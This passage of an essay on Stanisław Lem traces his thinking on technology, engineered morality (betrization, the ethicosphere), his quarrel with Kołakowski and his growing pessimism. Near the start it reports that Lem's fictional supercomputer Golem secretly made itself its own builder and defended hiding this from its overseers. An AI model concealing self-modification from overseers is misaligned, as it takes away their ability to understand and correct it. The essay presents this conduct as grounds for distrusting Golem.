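Yet Golem does not regard intelligence as a pure accident. Golem argues that even if humans had never existed, some species would eventually have become intelligent, because a process that runs long enough passes through all its possible states. Golem simply assumes that evolution is such a process. But evolution on a planet has only as long as the planet's sun lasts, and nothing guarantees that it will reach all its possible states in that time.

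It is uncertain how far Golem speaks for Lem. *Summa* also presents evolution as an improviser, but its verdict is milder than Golem's story of decline. Lem also gives the reader reason to distrust Golem. In a second fictional preface, the government side complains that Golem became its own builder without telling anyone. Golem defended this before Congress by remarking that Daedalus had not told Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax either.

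Zylinska reports that the critic Jerzy Jarzębski finds a logical weakness here. Lem believes that reason can develop without limit, outgrow human intelligence and move in some unspecified and possibly dangerous direction, perhaps towards a cosmic death. Jarzębski thinks traditional theology handles such endings better. He says Lem tends to give his fictional worlds a gateway to something beyond them, through which the ultimate questions disappear unanswered. Another difficulty is that if human reason is makeshift, a human writer is badly placed to know what unlimited reason would do. Lem could reply that he is more cautious in *Summa*, where he allows that acquiring knowledge may have a limit, as speed does, and compares people who plan to outbuild nature to ants who promise to carry off the Himalayas.

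Jarzębski said in an interview that Lem felt scientists were like monkeys waving razors, because he knew that many important discoveries were accidents, often dangerous ones.

### The man without conscience

Golem thinks a culture keeps its authority only while its members don't know that they invented it. Once anthropologists had compared the world's cultures, people could see that each might have been different, and they began to free themselves from all of them. Lem said something similar in his own name, without the machine's theory, in a 1994 interview with the scholar Peter Swirski.

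Zylinska quotes Lem as saying that "the traditionally inherited types of ethics are all rapidly becoming impotent". In her summary, he points to the collapse of authority, the decline of religion, extreme nationalism and regionalism, and various forms of escapism. People face a void, which produces a new type, the "man without conscience". Lem had already described part of the problem in *Summa*, where he argued that technology changes faster than customs can form, but in 1994 he also blames politics and the loss of faith.

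Lem's youth makes the word "new" hard to accept. Most of the men who murdered the Jews of Lwów grew up with churches, strict schools and inherited codes. Perhaps those codes had already failed by the 1930s. Lem could date the failure earlier, since he lists nationalism among its causes. Or perhaps the codes never restrained people much once a state told them to kill. In that case, conscience has not recently disappeared, and the remedy has more to do with states than with ethics.

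### Removing the aggression

In an essay in the later editions of *Dialogues*, Lem suggested that technology could become an ally of ethics by preventing harm in advance. He had already explored this idea in *Return from the Stars* (1961). Oramus compares the novel with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*, which also deal with how to make a stable, happy society out of quarrelsome and selfish people.

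The astronaut Hal Bregg comes home after a voyage that lasted ten years for him and 127 on Earth. While he was away, humanity introduced betrization, a compulsory treatment early in life in which enzymes act on the developing forebrain. According to Kobiela's account of the novel, it reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88 per cent and prevents people from associating violence with pleasure, while intelligence and personality are supposed to stay the same. It works without prohibitions, because killing doesn't occur to a treated person. Only 18 per cent of treated people could commit a mock murder on a dummy, and they had to be completely certain that it was a dummy.

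Wars are over, but the treatment also makes people 87 per cent less able, on average, to risk their own lives. Bregg finds a society with little curiosity, deep feeling or serious culture, where nobody wants to make dangerous voyages any more. Bregg also thinks the treatment has taken away part of human freedom.

Kobiela objects that most of what Bregg dislikes seems to come from the lost appetite for risk. Lem ties that appetite to aggression without showing that the two belong together. A treatment narrower than betrization might leave explorers and mountaineers as they are. Earth has also changed in other ways, such as mastering gravity, so the reader can't tell which change emptied the culture. Kobiela thinks the advantages of betrization, considered apart from the novel, seem to balance its defects. Bregg is also a biased witness. He boxes with another astronaut for pleasure, and when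 he notices a woman watching white-faced from a window, he freezes and takes a punch that puts him on his knees.

### A world that prevents harm

In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), Lem imagines a society that controls behaviour by changing people's surroundings rather than their brains. The traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet of intelligent birds, where the state of Luzania has filled its environment with microscopic devices that enforce good behaviour. Lem calls this the ethicosphere. It is supposed to make moral rules as binding as physical laws, so that hitting someone becomes as impossible as walking through a wall.

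An official invites Tichy to slap him. When Tichy swings, his sleeve stiffens like a tin pipe, because devices have detected the adrenaline, the tightening muscles and the changed electric charge on his skin. He takes off his jacket, but his shirt begins to react. He takes off the shirt and tries again, and the floor becomes so slippery that he falls on his back. The devices also cushion collisions, break down poisons and prevent disease.

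The inhabitants try hard to escape all this. They travel to the hostile neighbouring state, which has no such devices. When Tichy arrives, a stranger the system doesn't yet recognize, some of them kidnap him and try to kill him. In a commentary that Kobiela quotes, Lem complained that in Luzania external compulsion replaces morality that people have made their own. A computer in the novel that imitates the philosopher Bertrand Russell describes a vast number of invisible straitjackets.

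Kobiela doubts that the ethicosphere is a prison, because a prison takes away freedom, whereas the ethicosphere only makes bad acts fail. The critic Łukasz Kucharczyk, whom he cites, thinks Luzania may be morally worse than betrization, because its people still want to strike and never can. A character in the novel answers this objection by asking whether it isn't better if nobody can make a lampshade out of anybody, and says that those who are miserable unless others suffer can stay miserable. Lem called the artificial goodness highly suspect but thought nobody could say in the abstract whether it was worth having.

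Zylinska sees a hidden humanism in Lem. She reads his misanthropy as covering sorrow over the human condition and a wish for it to be better, which he can fulfil only in metaphysics or fiction. The two novels support her reading, since a writer who merely despised people would be unlikely to design a safer world for them twice. She also argues that Lem's criticism of Buddhism for withdrawing from politics partly applies to his own speculations. He did make a practical proposal, though, that researchers study how moral norms change and build models of the process.

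Both cures apply technology to its users instead of to other machines, and Kobiela argues that they are safety measures, because they prevent injury without changing moral character. This limits what they could do about people in power. Betrization would stop a ruler who enjoys war. But the advisers in *Summa* who let the tooth medicine through mean no harm, and betrization would not improve their foresight. The devices in Luzania detect anger in an attacker and fear in a victim. They would miss an official who calmly signs a mistaken order, because the official is not angry and the people the order will hurt in ten years are not yet afraid.

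## Did his views darken with age?

In Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), the critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote the commentary to Lem's collected works, says that Lem grew more pessimistic about humankind's future as he aged. Lem may have come to expect worse outcomes, or he may have lost trust in the remedies he once recommended. Or he may only have written more harshly about dangers he had seen all along, in which case his argument about control stayed the same.

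### What Lem thought in 1964

English readers can't assume that *Summa* records Lem's views in 1964. Leś (2015) points out in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* that Lem treated the book as an unfinished discussion and kept revising it. Majewski (2018) writes in *Between an Animal and a Machine* that Lem removed the original opening chapter, "Art and Technology", after the first edition and later expanded others. The English translation, made from the 1974 edition, lacks that chapter and "Twenty Years Later", the 1982 afterword to the fourth edition. A sentence in the translation may therefore date from as late as 1974, and readers can check only by comparing it with the first Polish edition.

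Some passages can be dated by their content. For instance, Lem discusses the Moon landing as a plan, so he very likely first wrote that passage before the landing in 1969. The first critics' responses are better evidence, because those critics could respond only to the first edition.

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, once a zealous young communist and by then a critic of the party, reviewed *Summa Technologiae* in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then the leading Polish literary monthly. He mainly complained that Lem mixed solid information about science with fantasies about the future, so that readers could not tell them apart. In Poland, he joked, people's real technological dreams were a telephone that could reach the suburbs of Warsaw and a glue that glued. Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, adds that Kołakowski thought Lem exaggerated what cybernetics could do and how much it would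 change culture.

In the same review, Kołakowski made the remark that Lem never forgot, calling him "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", by which he meant someone convinced that technology can solve every real human problem. So at least one serious reader found the early Lem too hopeful. But Kolwas reports that Kołakowski also granted that Lem was not a euphoric admirer of everything progress brings and that the book was full of dangers and conflicts.

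Kołakowski also discussed the black box that governs a society and people's reasons for not giving it full power, so Lem's rejection of machine rule was already in the first edition. Kołakowski observed that these reasons rest on values that no experiment can correct, and he thought this made Lem a philosopher in spite of himself. Lem's position fits poorly with the label Kołakowski had given him, because someone who refuses an efficient regulator on the grounds that people want to choose their own goals doesn't believe that every human problem has a technical solution.

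Lem answered in a debate on *Summa* in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* that he had too many reservations about the forces people had set in motion to be an apologist for technology. He said he was its ideologist only in the sense that a person in a dinghy in mid-ocean is an ideologist of oars, sail and mast. He kept repeating that the only cure for technology was another technology because he believed it was true, he said, not out of enthusiasm. (Majewski's footnotes give dates in the 1990s, which must be a slip, since Leś dates the debate to 1965 and Lem reprinted his contribution in 1975.) The debate also shows that Lem exaggerated when he later complained that *Summa* had sunk without a trace.

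Lem's early book *Summa* is very hopeful, though more about people than machines. Leś calls it optimistic because Lem trusted that humans were ultimately rational enough to take charge of their own evolution without outside help. Majewski reads the whole book as a utopian plan for humanity to redesign its own body. Both think Lem assumed human rationality more than he argued for it. Leś adds that Lem was never an unconditional technocrat.

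### Fewer illusions

By the early 1970s Lem was less sure that he could predict the future at all, whether good or bad. Brázda (2021), in *Kybernétův skeptický stín*, describes a 1973 note to readers in which Lem diagnosed himself with future shock, the American futurologist Alvin Toffler's term for the paralysis that comes from too much change. Information about the world was accumulating faster than he could rank it by importance, while people had to make decisions that might prove fatal for later generations. He felt he could no longer write books like *Solaris*. He also thought that some of his earlier work, with its technical paradises and apocalypses, could act on readers like a narcotic.

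The critic Stanisław Bereś interviewed Lem at length in 1981 and 1982. According to Akarinohon's *Stanislaw Lem*, censors interfered with the 1987 Polish edition of the resulting book, and the complete text appeared only in 2002, with newer conversations added. Brázda quotes from the 1986 German edition, so the remarks he takes from it cannot be late additions.

In those conversations Lem said he had only a microscopic number of illusions left. He thought that even the greatest work of the greatest human mind had never really improved anything in the world. He compared prediction to forecasting a chess game in which either player may at any moment pull out a knife or break the board over the other's head. He no longer claimed to make forecasts. Kolwas reports that he called his works "thought models", meant to show how seemingly sound reasoning can go wrong.

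Brázda, who draws on both the note and the conversations, says that Lem in this period saw no chance of humanity developing harmoniously unless people changed so completely that they stopped being human. Looking for an easier way, in Lem's view, was like trying to square the circle. In *Summa*, he had treated redesigning the species as just one possibility worth considering. On this point Lem did lose trust in the remedies, but he did so before he was old, since he turned sixty in 1981.

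### Politics as the obstacle

In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, the American critic Csicsery-Ronay (1986) asked Lem how he imagined restoring social control over technology in the era of Star Wars, the American plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Lem replied in writing that people could in theory tame technological evolution in a world without antagonism. In the actual world, he said, neither side trusted the other to keep its agreements, so each did everything it could to avoid falling behind. He did not blame science for this, but pointed to the rivalry of East and West and to the violence of Islamic extremists, which appeared in none of the hundreds of scenarios written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He saw "no universal cure".

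Lem had already blamed politics in *Summa*, but he also thought then that global antagonism was becoming obsolete. In 1986 he thought it was rising. He also expected acid rain, the death of forests and mass starvation in the Third World to get worse despite any local relief. His forecasts had darkened, but he still thought control was possible in principle and still saw politics as the obstacle.

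In a postscript to the interview, Lem wrote that nobody can freeze technology at any stage, because each change sets off others. Politicians arguing about Star Wars seemed to him not to realise this. The postscript is consistent with his earlier statement in *Summa* that people can speed technology up or slow it down, since a government that can slow a process may still be unable to stop it, and Lem had never claimed that anyone could stop technology.

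The Cold War was over within five years. If the rivalry between the blocs had been the main reason for Lem's gloom, he should have become more hopeful about human control over technology in the 1990s.

### The quarrel with Kołakowski

Lem's 1991 essay "Thirty Years Later" was triumphant, but about his own foresight. It appeared in the popular-science monthly *Wiedza i Życie* as a reply to Kołakowski, who had reprinted his old review of *Summa* unchanged in a 1989 collection. About half of the essay consists of excerpts from *Summa*, where Lem had described phantomatics, his word for technology that produces illusions nobody can tell from reality. Kołakowski had treated the idea as a fairy tale, and now engineers were building virtual reality. One company, W-Industries, forbade its staff to drive for half an hour after a simulated drive, and Lem took this as proof that people could already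 confuse simulation with reality.

Lem accused the philosopher Kołakowski of never having bothered to learn what technology had achieved, and pointedly alluded to Kołakowski's communist past. Leś also mentions Lem's disappointment that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book on virtual reality. Electronic Book Review's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* describes the essay as a sober correction to the exaggerated claims others were then making about the new devices.

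Kołakowski answered in a letter that he had never denied that illusions could improve. He had doubted that they could become perfect, and he wrote that anyone who wanted a convincing erotic encounter with the young Greta Garbo would still have to wait. The rest of the letter was about Lem's vanity. In 1996 Lem admitted that he had "sinned with triumphalism". He wrote that the existing equipment was to his phantomatics as a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769 is to a new Mercedes.

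Kołakowski was right about the equipment, but, as Lem said, the idea had not been a fairy tale. Majewski thinks the quarrel rested on a misunderstanding, since the review contained a good deal of praise and Lem saw only the condemnation. The two men's views on control were closer than either admitted. In his essay, Lem is more confident as a forecaster and more bitter as an author, but he offers no new view on whether anyone can control technology.

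### Why he stopped writing fiction

In Lem's last novel, *Fiasco* (1987), a human expedition reaches the planet Quinta, whose inhabitants do not want contact, and eventually destroys it. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that the main point was the trap created by an arms race between sides that cannot trust each other. Konior thinks the title reflects Lem's deep doubt that humanity can cope with what it does not understand. Lem spent his remaining two decades writing essays and columns.

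He gave his reasons in "Why I Fell Silent", published in 1992 in the liberal Catholic weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny*. Brázda summarises them as a feeling of futility. Lem was both for and against many things. He opposed censorship but would have censored certain texts, and he could accept neither rescuing all of the world's starving people nor choosing which of them to rescue. His opinions also didn't influence anyone's decisions. He thought that nobody could stop the accelerating disasters and that people could aim only for the lesser evil. Although the Cold War had ended, he was no more hopeful about human control over technology. He went back to writing columns after two years, but not to novels.

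Lem began with cybernetics, the science of steering, but came to doubt anyone who claimed to steer well. Brázda contrasts him with the *kybernetes*, the Greek helmsman who gave cybernetics its name and who must always know what to do.

Still, the fact that Lem stopped writing novels is weak evidence that he changed his mind about technology. Konior notes that in the 1960s, at the height of his success, Lem was already saying he would like to give up science fiction to write about science. He also had artistic reasons, telling Csicsery-Ronay that a story about a few individuals could no longer reflect what was happening to a whole planet. And fear for the world may earlier have brought him back to novels. He returned to novels with plots in the 1980s, after a decade of reviewing and introducing imaginary books, and he guessed that the growing East–West conflict, the Star Wars plan and his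 dilemmas as a Pole had driven him to it.

### The late columns

In the 1990s Lem wrote pieces for the Polish edition of *PC Magazine*, which he collected with others in books such as *The Megabit Bomb* (1999). Most of them return to the subjects of *Summa*. Majewski finds that by then Lem had only a mild interest in technology, limited to the harm it does. Majewski attributes this to disappointment, because Lem had wanted people to use technology more ethically as it grew more powerful, and they had not.

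In *W kręgu eseistyki Stanisława Lema* (2022), Siewierski, who translated Lem's essays into Portuguese, offers a plainer explanation for the change of tone. The early treatises are full of digressions and rival hypotheses that cast doubt on one another, whereas the late essays are short and reach definite conclusions. He thinks Lem was trying to state some of his earlier results more precisely. Kołakowski had noticed in 1964 that Lem protected his predictions with many a "maybe" and "if". A magazine column has little room for such qualifiers, so even an unchanged opinion would sound harsher there.

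His complaints about the internet, for which Leś says he had no respect, continue a worry he expressed decades before most people had heard of it. The title *The Megabit Bomb* repeats the heading of his account of the information barrier in *Summa*. In a story from *The Cyberiad* (1965), the robot inventors defeat a pirate who craves knowledge by building a demon that buries him in true but useless facts. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, read the story as a warning that unfiltered information leaves people in a stupor instead of enlightening them.

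Lem also still recommended the remedy he had proposed in *Summa*, which was for science to imitate life as a technology. In a late essay that Siewierski quotes, he says he has called for this again and again, as if in an empty desert. According to Siewierski, Lem's anger in his last years was at the crude use people made of discoveries he had hoped for. In another late passage, Lem asks how creatures who can hand down culture as well as genes manage to learn nothing from a history drowned in blood. The title of his last collection of columns, *Rasa drapieżców* (2006), means "a race of predators" and refers to humans.

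Lem also became disillusioned with scientists. In the Academia interview, Jarzębski recalls how much Lem had admired the Soviet scientists he met, because they seemed willing to sacrifice themselves for the truth. Later Lem saw greed, plagiarism and falsified results. This disillusionment undermines his remedies more than any complaint about the internet, because if the problems technology causes can be solved only with more technology, honest people have to develop it.

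### Lost faith or old distrust?

Lem can be read as a believer in technology who lost his faith, or as someone who distrusted it from the start and later changed only his tone and targets. Konior's account has elements of both. She finds that *Summa* is ambiguous about how people should approach technological change, and that Lem was neither a technophobe nor a naive technocrat when he wrote it. But she also describes his "growing pessimism" and traces it partly to his life under Nazi and Soviet rule. The war and the Stalinist years came before *Summa*, however, so they can explain why he was wary in 1964 but not why he became gloomier afterwards.

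Polak and Krzanowski reject the idea that Lem's forecasts came true because he was a pessimist. They credit his method, which combined thought experiments with an understanding of people and societies, and they describe his attitude to technology as more sceptical than pessimistic. Their argument is persuasive about the forecasts, since pessimism alone would not have led Lem to predict virtual reality. But the works they examine, *Summa*, *Fables for Robots* and *The Cyberiad*, all date from 1964 and 1965, so the argument has little bearing on whether his views changed later. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut had called him a master of incurable pessimism by 1989, before any of the columns in *The Megabit Bomb*.

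The dated texts support the second reading where machines are concerned, because Lem never had the faith in them that he is supposed to have lost. He rejected the idea of letting a black box govern society in the first edition of *Summa*, and in 1965 he defended technology only as a castaway defends his oars. But his outlook on people and the world changed, as well as his tone. By the early 1980s he had stopped believing that people could develop harmoniously while remaining human, by 1986 he expected the world's political and environmental troubles to get worse, and later he lost confidence in scientists. In 1964 he had trusted that people would eventually be rational enough to use the remedies he proposed. He kept recommending at least one of them to the end, but he no longer expected anyone to use it well.
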